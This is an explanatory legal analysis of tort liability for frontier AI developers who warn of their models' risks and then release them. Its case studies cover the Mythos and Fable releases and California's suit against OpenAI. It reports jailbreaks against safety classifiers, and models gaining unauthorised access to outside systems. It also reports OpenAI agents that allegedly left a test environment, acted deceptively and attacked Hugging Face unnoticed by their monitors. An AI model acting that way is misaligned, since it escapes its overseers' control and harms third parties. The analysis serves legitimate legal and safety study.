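# Liability for frontier AI developers who release models after warning of their risks

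## How a company's own warning can be used against it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI models. Several have warned that their models could help attackers break into computer systems or damage essential services, and then released versions of those models. If an attacker used one to cut off a city's electricity or destroy a bank's records, the victims might sue the developer, and their lawyers would read the warnings to the jury. A government's earlier review or approval of the model might complicate the suit if it reduced the company's responsibility.

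In the United States, the answers lie mostly in tort law, which lets people claim money from those whose wrongful conduct harmed them. Judges made most of this law case by case, and each of the 50 states has its own version. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law applies to a new technology automatically, before any legislature acts. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, is also a reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute project described in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute publishes the Restatements, summaries of the law that courts often follow.

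A developer's warning can appear in a chief executive's speech, the risk factors of a securities filing, an internal memo, or a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Both sides in a lawsuit can use the same warning. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) summarise the plaintiff's case in two words, "foreseeable" and "knew", and expect company lawyers to press for less candour. The defence, they write, would reply that the companies spoke often about the dangers and worked hard to reduce them. The strength of either argument depends on what an injured person has to prove.

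### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. The person who sues, the plaintiff, must prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that the plaintiff must show that each element is more likely than not.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, offer a hypothetical case to test the elements. A company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how criminals might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to build a computer worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, and the worm causes millions of dollars in property damage. The criminal could not have done this without the model, or with a properly safeguarded one.

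A claimant must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care, which is the legal obligation to be careful towards a particular class of people. By default, a company owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. A developer can therefore owe it to the owner of an infected machine who isn't its customer. But courts sometimes rule out a whole category of claims. Some have refused to hold gun manufacturers liable for foreseeable misuse of their guns, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard to administer.

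Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. The test is objective, so a developer is not excused because it did not know about a technique its competitors commonly use. Breaking a safety statute or ignoring industry practice counts heavily against a defendant. Following industry practice helps but does not prove reasonable care, since a whole industry can be careless.

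To prove causation, the plaintiff must show two things. The first is that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness; showing that the defendant's model was involved is not enough. If the company carelessly skipped a month of tests, for example, the plaintiff must show that those tests would have led it to hold the model back or add a safeguard that worked. The second is proximate cause, which means that the link between the carelessness and the harm is close enough to make blaming the defendant fair. A criminal's act can break that link, but under the modern trend it does so only if the defendant could not have foreseen the act.

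In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) thinks causation may be the hardest element for plaintiffs to prove in AI cases. A developer's warning is of limited use for this, because it bears on whether the crime was foreseeable, not on which model the attacker used. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may have logs that show whether the attacker used it, but victims have much less evidence if anyone can download the model.

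The last element of negligence is damage, normally injury to a person or to property. The economic loss rule usually excludes purely financial loss, which is a difficulty for a bank bringing a claim.

### The Hand formula

Reasonable care is a vague standard, and the best-known attempt to make it more exact came in a court case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but it sank because nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The attendant had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose. The court had to decide whether the owner should bear part of the loss for leaving it unattended.

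Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who does without the precaution is careless when

B < P × L

that is, when the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He looked at the short January days and the wartime bustle of the harbour, where tugs were constantly shifting barges about, and held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during the working hours of daylight. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

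An invented example shows how the formula might work against a developer. A company has a model ready for release. Its system card puts the chance that attackers will use the model to cripple a regional power grid within a year at 2 per cent. The card adds that a better misuse filter, three months away, would cut the figure to 0.5 per cent. The company releases the model at once, and the attack happens. At trial an expert puts the physical damage from such an attack at $20 billion, and the company's accounts show that three months' delay would have cost it $200 million in profit. Most precautions reduce a risk without abolishing it, so the right P is the reduction:

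- expected loss avoided by waiting: (2% − 0.5%) × $20 billion = $300 million
- burden of waiting: $200 million

On these figures, the release was careless. The plaintiff needed an expert to estimate the size of the loss (L), but the company had supplied the probability of harm (P) and would have trouble calling its own estimate unreliable. If the card had also included a damage estimate, the plaintiff would have had both numbers from the company.

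The company could respond that the new filter would only have brought the risk down to 1.5 per cent. If so, waiting would have cost $200 million to avoid $100 million of expected loss, and releasing at once was reasonable. The company could also argue that the $200 million figure for B is too low. Ramakrishnan stresses that negligence law, unlike stricter forms of liability, leaves room to count an activity's benefits to other people. Suppose that hospitals and software firms would have used the model during those three months to find and repair their own security flaws, and that this was worth $150 million. The burden of delay would then rise to $350 million, and releasing at once would be reasonable.

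Small changes in uncertain numbers can therefore decide the outcome, but they matter less when the possible harm is enormous. Ramakrishnan imagines a catastrophe costing $200 billion and a developer choosing among three safety programmes: $10 million cuts the risk from 2 to 1 per cent, $50 million cuts it to 0.5 per cent, and $200 million cuts it to 0.1 per cent. Even the step from the $50 million programme to the $200 million one easily passes Hand's test, because the extra $150 million removes $800 million of expected loss.

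Real trials do not follow Hand's formula neatly. California's jury instruction contains no equation, and commentary published with Hand's opinion calls the formula "somewhat misleading" because people can value each of its terms in many ways. Jurors may also react badly to a company that put such a calculation in writing. The formula is most useful for identifying what the two sides will argue about.

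### What a warning can prove

The most basic use of a warning is to show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected this kind of harm. The plaintiff does not have to show that anyone predicted the particular attack. According to Och, courts ask whether a reasonable company should have anticipated the general category of risk and taken proportionate steps against it. A developer that has written about attacks on power companies will struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable, even if the attacker's method was new.

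Van der Merwe and colleagues expect developers' own acknowledgements of misuse, along with outside experts' warnings, to support a finding that misuse was foreseeable. They add that foreseeability is a flexible concept, so a judge who thinks liability would be unfair may call a harm unforeseeable regardless of what the company wrote.

A warning can also prove notice, meaning that the defendant actually knew of the danger. Ordinary negligence does not require actual knowledge, because a company is also answerable for what it should have known. But if the warning came before the release, the company cannot say that it learned of the problem along with everyone else. Notice may also raise the required level of care. Ramakrishnan quotes *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 drug case in which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum. It runs from giving a warning, through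 giving a stronger one, to keeping the product off the market when its maker knows or should know that nobody should use it.

Scholars disagree about whether a court could take that last step in an AI case. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues that courts in negligence cases examine precautions and rarely consider the decision to carry on a dangerous activity at all, so a claim would fail if no known precaution would have stopped the model's behaviour. He favours strict liability, under which the developer pays however careful it was. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. The disagreement matters most when a developer has admitted that nobody yet knows how to make a model safe. That admission could help a defendant on Weil's reading of the law, but on Ramakrishnan's it would come close to conceding negligence, and a company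 that relied on it in court would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan's reading seems the safer prediction, if only because developers appear to share it. He found no case in which one had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

Courts award punitive damages to punish a defendant, on top of compensation. The Restatement allows them for outrageous conduct, including "reckless indifference to the rights of others", and a leading treatise describes conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. A company's warning shows that it knew of the risk, but other evidence, such as a cancelled test or an overruled safety team, is needed to show that it disregarded that risk. A company that described a danger and then spent six months and a good deal of money trying to reduce it was not indifferent, even if its efforts failed.

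### General and specific warnings

How much a warning proves depends on how closely it matches what happened. The statements in this table are invented.

| Statement | Use to a plaintiff | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| "AI may be the most dangerous technology ever built." (speech) | Slight: the speaker took AI risk seriously | Too vague to guide any decision, and likely to frighten jurors |
| "Criminals may use models like ours against power companies." (securities filing) | Foreseeability of that kind of attack | Concerns no particular model |
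| "Model X can complete most steps of an attack on grid software." (system card) | Foreseeability, and notice about Model X | The same card describes the safeguards |
| "The filter misses one attack in five, and we launch on Monday." (internal memo) | Notice, and some evidence of recklessness | One employee's view, perhaps of an early version |

Real statements do not always fit one category. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its newest models had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement is specific about the model and what it can do. But finding vulnerabilities is also the first step in fixing them, so the company can say it was describing a defensive tool. A plaintiff would want to use the announcement together with something the company wrote about attackers.

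The warning also has to describe the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. If a computer worm shut down the plaintiff's factory, a detailed warning that the model might help someone make a biological weapon does little more than show that the developer knew criminals would try to use its product.

### Getting the statement before the jury

Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. In federal courts, a company's own warning is not hearsay when the other side offers it against the company, under Rule 801(d)(2) in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025). The rule covers statements by anyone the company authorised to speak on the subject, and statements by employees on matters within the scope of their jobs, made while they held those jobs. A system card and a chief executive's speech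 about the company's models should qualify easily, and so should a safety researcher's memo on a model that the researcher was testing. An interview that the researcher gives after resigning would not qualify as an employee's statement.

According to the drafters' notes to *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay*, courts admit a party's own statements against it because each side in the adversary system answers for its own words. The court needs no guarantee that the statements are trustworthy. The speaker need not have had first-hand knowledge, and the statement may be an opinion. A developer therefore cannot keep out an executive's prediction by objecting that it was speculation, though it can make that argument to the jury. The notes add that a company's books and records can be used against it even if it never meant outsiders to see them.

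The statement also does not have to be a confession. The drafters stopped calling these statements "admissions" in 2011 because a statement can qualify even if it admitted nothing and did the company no harm when it was made, as they explain in a passage quoted in *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents*. A company's boast about its model's hacking skill would therefore qualify.

State courts have their own rules of evidence, often similar to the federal ones. In California, home to several frontier developers, the rule on authorised statements is worded more narrowly and may cover only statements to outsiders, according to the notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence. A memo written for colleagues might therefore need to be admitted on another ground there.

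A party cannot use this route to bring in its own statements, as teaching notes from Indiana University explain, so a developer cannot simply hand the jury its system card as proof that its safeguards worked. But if the plaintiff reads out one paragraph of the card, Rule 106 lets the company introduce any other part that the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time. The company can also call the engineers who built the safeguards to testify. If it strengthens the safeguards after the attack, Rule 407 stops the plaintiff from using the improvement to prove that the earlier version was negligent or defective.

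Under Rule 403, the judge can exclude even a relevant statement if a danger such as unfair prejudice or confusing the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Prejudice is unfair when it could lead jurors to decide on an improper basis, and UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time [Rule 403]* gives anger, sympathy and fear as examples. Damage to one side's case is not enough, since most evidence causes it, and *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* observes that if it were enough, the rule would exclude confessions first.

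In a suit over a three-day power cut, a judge may well exclude a remark that AI might end the human race, because it has almost no bearing on whether this model had adequate safeguards and could easily frighten a juror. The system card's passage on grid software is much harder to exclude, because its relevance is what makes it damaging to the company. The judge can also take a middle course and admit a statement for a single purpose, for instance by telling jurors that they may treat it only as evidence of what the company knew.

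### What a warning does for the defence

A company that looked for dangers, wrote them down and acted on them has evidence of reasonable care that a competitor that stayed silent lacks. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI relied on this kind of record in its answer, saying that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and pointing to the safety scorecard it publishes. A developer has to persuade a jury that it behaved sensibly given what it knew, not that its model was harmless, and a dated record of tests, results and changes is about the best way to do that.

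Warnings also let users take precautions. A hospital that has read that a model sometimes misjudges the safety of computer code can have a person check the code before installing it. If the hospital ignores the warning, the developer can argue that the hospital is at fault. Choi notes that courts have sometimes reduced or removed the duty owed to people who knowingly accepted a risk. This argument is weak against bystanders, such as a household that loses its heating in a power cut, because they did not agree to the risk and have probably never heard of a system card.

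Describing safeguards also carries a risk. Och warns that plaintiffs may cite a company's internal policies and public commitments as the standard of care it set for itself and then failed to meet. She advises companies to keep such policies, but to make them realistic and follow them.

A company might conclude that it is safer to say less or test less. Ramakrishnan thinks liability pushes developers that way, and finds this disturbing because society depends on these companies to discover what their models can do. But silence protects a company only partly, because it can still be held liable for what it should have known, and a jury may treat a failure to test as careless in itself. California and New York have also passed laws requiring large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, so some of this documentation is no longer optional.

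### Design defects and failure to warn

Plaintiffs will usually add a claim in product liability, the branch of tort law that makes sellers pay for harm done by defective products. The two kinds of defect that matter most for AI are design defects and failures to warn. A product has a design defect if every unit, not just a badly made one, is more dangerous than it should be. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh the risks of the design against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative, a test close to the Hand formula. A failure-to-warn claim concerns a product that reached people without adequate instructions or notice of its dangers.

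A developer can answer a failure-to-warn claim by pointing to its warnings, provided that they were clear and reached the people who needed them. In a design claim, however, the same warnings can help the plaintiff. A system card that describes a weak filter, and a better one in preparation, largely describes the safer alternative. Warnings also do little about deliberate misuse, because telling the public that criminals might exploit a model does not stop a criminal from doing so.

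Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability, which is often thought of as strict, as a mixture of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies from state to state. In 2024 they wrote that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical one. By October 2026, VandeHei and Allen were reporting that chatbots were being treated as products. Product liability probably would not cover a model that its developer never sells and that escapes from an internal test and does damage outside, so the victims would have to rely on negligence.

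## Claude Mythos: a model withheld as too risky, then released with safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, mainly because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nine weeks later the company released a closely related model to the public with safeguards. Few episodes fit the pattern of warning and release so closely, and most of the evidence is in documents that Anthropic published.

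### The releases of 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after the company's first 24-hour review of whether a model might damage its own systems. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published on 7 April, said that the jump in capabilities "has led us to decide not to make it generally available". The company had first tried the model internally and with a small outside group, and a staff member described the feedback as "overwhelmingly clear" in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

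Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme for finding and repairing flaws before attackers could use them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase among the partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, once it had better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

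On 9 June Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough and launched two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, did not have the cybersecurity restrictions. Both went offline after a government order on 12 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

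Later releases kept this arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, dated 1 September, again described one model with two levels of safeguards. The 5.2 versions followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that everyone can use Fable because of its safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, still warns that such capabilities "could be misused to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons".

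### What Anthropic said about banks and power grids

A household that lost its electricity would want to show that Anthropic had said Mythos could help someone attack a power grid. Anthropic came close to saying this in its April announcement but did not. The company's statements on infrastructure cover quite different subjects.

| Source | What Anthropic wrote | Subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
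| Anthropic, announcement of 7 April | The software behind banking systems and power grids "has always contained bugs", some of them serious | Existing weaknesses that any attacker might use |
| Anthropic, system card of 7 April | Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment | A limit on what the model could do |
| Anthropic, launch of 9 June | Without safeguards, Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" | The model's hacking skill, with no mention of banks or grids |
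| Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), 30 June | The worst failures of the safeguards would include one used to cause "a devastating impact on critical power grids or banking systems" | An example of an emergency needing an immediate response |
| Anthropic, list of blocked uses, after the July relaunch | The classifiers should block digital sabotage of power and water, and security testing of payment and interbank systems | What the safeguards are for |

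A lawyer could still argue foreseeability from Anthropic's April announcement, where the company wrote that banks and grids run on flawed software, that Mythos surpassed almost all humans at exploiting such flaws, and that the fallout "for economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe if these abilities spread. A jury could reasonably put those statements together when deciding whether this general kind of harm was foreseeable. From July the company would have very little room to dispute the point, because it had set its filters to block sabotage of the power supply. Planning for an emergency is different from predicting one, but the filters show that the company had considered the possibility.

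News reports used stronger language. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Fable's safeguards as stopping ordinary coders from using the model to, in the reporter's words, "hack infrastructure". A photo caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) states that Anthropic had deemed the model "too dangerous to release", but the April announcement does not use those words. If a claimant offered the caption to prove what Anthropic said, it would normally be hearsay, because the rule that admits a company's own statements does not cover a journalist's paraphrase. The claimant would do better to use the original documents, which are easy to get.

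The coverage may be more useful to the defence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) reports that the April warning caused panic among executives and government officials. If a power company's executives read the warning and left known flaws unrepaired, Anthropic could argue that they should share the blame.

### The claimant's case

Anthropic's warning was unusually specific, naming the model and giving examples of what it could do. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls and other critical infrastructure, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. It had also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. According to the Anthropic system card, outside testers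 watched it complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks from start to finish on its own. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four incidents in which Claude models, tested without their release safeguards, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

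The claimant would then ask what had changed between April and June. In June Anthropic recalled that it had hoped to release such a model once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". But the same announcement reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial testing period. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. The claimant could argue that Anthropic should have given the institute another month. As with any skipped test, it would be difficult to prove that the extra month would have exposed the weakness that the attacker later used.

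Some of Anthropic's phrases would sound bad in court. It wrote that its priority was "to safely release Fable as soon as we could". The claimant's lawyer would emphasize "as soon as we could". Anthropic's lawyer would point to "safely" and to the rest of the sentence, in which the company accepted safeguards that blocked too much so that it could release the model early.

Project Glasswing may be the claimant's best evidence. To prove negligence, the claimant must identify a precaution that the company could have taken. Anthropic had already designed restricted access and operated it for nine weeks, so it could hardly call that precaution impractical. It would have to argue that keeping access restricted would have sacrificed too much, both in public benefits and in its own sales. It has evidence for this, such as the payments company Stripe's report that Fable 5 did in a day a software conversion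 that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

### The developer's case

Anthropic can answer that it acted as a careful company would. It withheld the model even though its policy on catastrophic risk did not require it to, according to a footnote in the Anthropic system card. It used the delay to repair the software that attackers would have targeted, and released the model publicly only after building new safeguards. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams.

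Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking the classifiers, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. One outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them. In separate hacking tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, though no one tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

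These precautions are more convincing as evidence of care because they made the product less useful. The company deliberately set its filters so strictly that they blocked many harmless requests. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complaining that Fable rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". A company indifferent to the danger would not have annoyed its customers like this, so a claim for punitive damages looks weak on the public record. Internal emails could change that, for example if they showed managers overruling the people who ran the tests.

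The failed attack on operational technology would also help Anthropic, at least in a case about a grid, because it suggests that in April the company had some reason to think the model could not carry out an attack on physical equipment. But the system card describes the results as a lower bound, since the model kept improving as testers let it do more work. Later models were also stronger. On CyScenarioBench, a test of cybersecurity skill, Anthropic reports 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2. A defence based on what Mythos Preview could not do in April would be much weaker if the attack came in December.

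### Whether a warning about Mythos counts against Fable

Anthropic would object that the April warning described a model without blocking safeguards, whereas the public received one with them. The warning would therefore give a jury little evidence of how dangerous the released model was.

The objection has some force, but it would probably not keep the warning out of evidence. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, so what it wrote about Mythos is a good description of what an attacker could reach if Fable's safeguards failed. Under the Hand formula, the April warning is mainly evidence of the size of the possible loss, and the safeguard tests are evidence of its probability. A jury could therefore use the warning to decide how good the safeguards had to be.

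The warning's importance would also depend on how the attacker used the model. The warning would be central if a criminal bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the abilities they restrict, but it would have little to do with the harm if the criminal asked Fable only for ordinary help that the safeguards rightly allowed, such as tidying up code. An attacker might also steal a Glasswing partner's login and use Mythos 5 directly. The April warning would then apply fully, and the dispute would be about how well Anthropic had vetted its partners and monitored their accounts.

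### After someone finds a way round the safeguards

At the launch, Anthropic wrote that it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It aimed to make any that remained slow and expensive enough for the company to catch them first. Three days later, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. These candid statements would make it hard for Anthropic to argue that a crime was unforeseeable and therefore broke the causal link between its conduct and the harm.

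Expecting that bypasses exist is still weaker evidence than knowing of a particular one. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method gave access only to routine defensive work and that weaker models could do the same things, but it trained a new classifier, which blocked the method in more than 99 per cent of cases.

Once a company has such a report, the court would look closely at dates. Anthropic can change the safeguards for all users at once because users reach the model through its own service or a few cloud companies, whereas a carmaker has to persuade owners to bring in their cars. Fixing a known bypass is therefore comparatively quick, and a long delay would be hard to excuse. The claimant would have a strong case if an attacker used the reported method while the company was still deciding what to do. If the company had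 promptly fixed the bypass and the attacker used a different method, the claimant would be back to arguing about the general warning.

The repair could also become evidence, because Rule 407 excludes only improvements made after the injury. A victim of an attack in August could tell the jury about a classifier that Anthropic added in June. The claimant could also hold Anthropic to its statement that it will begin countermeasures immediately once it confirms a bypass of the most severe kind.

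Anthropic's tests of other models may help it dispute causation. It named eight models, including two from OpenAI, that could produce the same exploit demonstration that Fable 5 had produced. If an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, Anthropic can argue that the harm would have happened without Fable. This argument works only if the attacker would have turned to another model, which is difficult to prove about a criminal who may never be caught. Five of the eight models were also Anthropic's own, so the claimant might add them to the lawsuit. The argument also fails for any attack that needed the abilities that made Mythos unusual.

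### The claim that warnings are marketing

Some critics dismissed the warnings about Mythos as marketing, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Some researchers had similarly accused OpenAI of seeking publicity after it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 because it feared malicious uses. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

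The critics can point out that partners would have to pay for Mythos once their free use ran out, and that the public version arrived in less than three months. But Anthropic also reported real flaws to the people who maintained the software, who repaired them, and it gave up nine weeks of general sales. A statement can express sincere concern and also serve as publicity.

Anthropic would find it awkward to argue in court that its warnings were just marketing, or puffery, the legal term for vague boasting that no reasonable person would treat as fact. Puffery is mainly a defence against people who say that an advertisement misled them. A statement that a model found a particular flaw in OpenBSD is not vague, and the system card contains pages of measurements. The company would also be telling a jury that it had exaggerated a danger when speaking to governments and customers, which could make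 the jury distrust it and lead to claims for misrepresentation.

The claimant would have a different problem, because proving notice requires showing that Anthropic believed its warnings, and it would be strange to also argue that they were only a sales technique. American procedure allows inconsistent claims in the alternative, but jurors may not be impressed. The claimant's lawyer would do better to argue that Anthropic knew of the danger and profited from talking about it. That would slightly strengthen a claim for punitive damages, though it would not prove recklessness.

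The critics' argument might matter most if they were right that Mythos was much less capable than Anthropic suggested. The attack might then have succeeded without the model, and the claim could fail on causation regardless of what the company had written.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

All these arguments about care would matter much less if a court applied strict liability. Courts already do so for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity qualifies if it meets two conditions:

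- it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care
- it is not a matter of common usage

Many courts still use the older Restatement (Second), which lists six factors, including the degree of risk, the size of the possible harm, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, and the activity's value to the community.

To support the first condition, a claimant would quote Anthropic's statement that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, as an admission that care cannot remove the danger. Even if the statement helped the company in a negligence case, here it would help to show why negligence law is not enough. But the remaining risk must also be highly significant, and Anthropic's position is that its safeguards reduced Fable's risks to about the level of models already on the market. The claimant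 would reply that a small chance of an enormous harm can be highly significant too.

Judge Richard Posner explained the logic in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He refused to impose strict liability on the shipper because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. His reasoning weighs against strict liability for an AI developer if better classifiers would have stopped an attack, and in favour of it if no known safeguard would have.

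Gabriel Weil makes the fullest case for extending the doctrine in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should treat the training and release of advanced AI systems with unpredictable and hard-to-control capabilities as abnormally dangerous. His reasoning is largely economic. In an invented example, a developer has adopted every safeguard worth its cost, but a 0.5 per cent chance of an attack causing $20 billion in losses remains. The expected loss is $100 million, which is more than the $80 million the company expects to earn from the release.

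- If negligence law examines only the safeguards, the company owes nothing. It releases the model and leaves the expected loss of $100 million with the potential victims.
- Under strict liability it expects to pay $100 million to earn $80 million, so it waits or looks for a better safeguard.

A court would not need to identify the missing precaution, because the company knows most about its own model and would have a reason to look for it. Weil also recognises that the worst disasters would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe, even without the reckless conduct such awards now normally require.

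One objection to strict liability is that it could stop useful releases. If the public would gain another $150 million from the model in the example, bringing its total benefit to $230 million, society loses when the company withholds it. Courts can count that benefit under negligence law, whereas Weil's approach relies more on the company charging users what the model is worth to them, which it often cannot do. Hospitals and software firms, for example, pay nothing when someone else's discovery of a flaw makes them safer.

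The doctrine also fits crime poorly, because its first condition assumes that everybody takes reasonable care, and a hacker does not. American courts have generally refused to treat making or selling handguns as abnormally dangerous, partly because the danger comes from what people do with the guns. But in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska applied strict liability to those responsible for an explosives store near Anchorage, even though thieves had blown it up to hide their theft. That precedent would fit a theft of Mythos from Anthropic's computers better than a customer's misuse of Fable.

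Common usage is a further obstacle. The Restatement's commentary treats power lines as common usage because they reach nearly everyone, and in its June statement Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Weil's supporters can say that the relevant activity is building and releasing frontier models, which only a few companies do, but only a few companies run power lines too.

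A court would therefore have to stretch the present doctrine to cover Fable 5, and most judges would probably leave that to a legislature. The first condition also requires physical harm, so a bank that had lost only money would gain little from the change. Strict liability would have one advantage for developers, however, because a frank system card would hurt them less than it does under negligence. Once a court had classified the activity as abnormally dangerous, a victim seeking compensation would no longer need to prove what the company knew.

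## The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Its arguments about a real attack are similar to those made about Mythos, which concern a hypothetical one.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well its experimental models could hack at the time. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that its agents were involved.

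On 3 August, fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, they wrote that the company posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" (City & State PA, 2026). California opened a formal investigation the same month. It served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

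Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, was not satisfied with OpenAI's response. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. He has yet to prove his allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says that the company has dealt "constructively" with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

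### How California argues that the attack was foreseeable

California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues first that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it can hardly present hacking by AI as a surprise. The older warnings only loosely match what happened, however. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which OpenAI staff helped to write, was mostly about people misusing the technology, whereas nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

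Bonta therefore also alleges that OpenAI had more specific and more recent knowledge. He says the company knew its models could find new vulnerabilities and carry out attacks on their own, and knew they behaved unpredictably and sometimes deceptively to finish a task, but still removed their safeguards for testing. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computing resources.

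In a suit for damages, the amount OpenAI owes could depend heavily on whether it missed the signs or saw them and carried on. Missing them would mean it monitored its tests carelessly, while carrying on regardless would come much closer to the conscious disregard that punitive damages require. OpenAI says it heard about the attack from the victim, which supports the view that it missed the signs. But in saying so, it also concedes that its own monitoring had failed to catch hundreds of agents at work.

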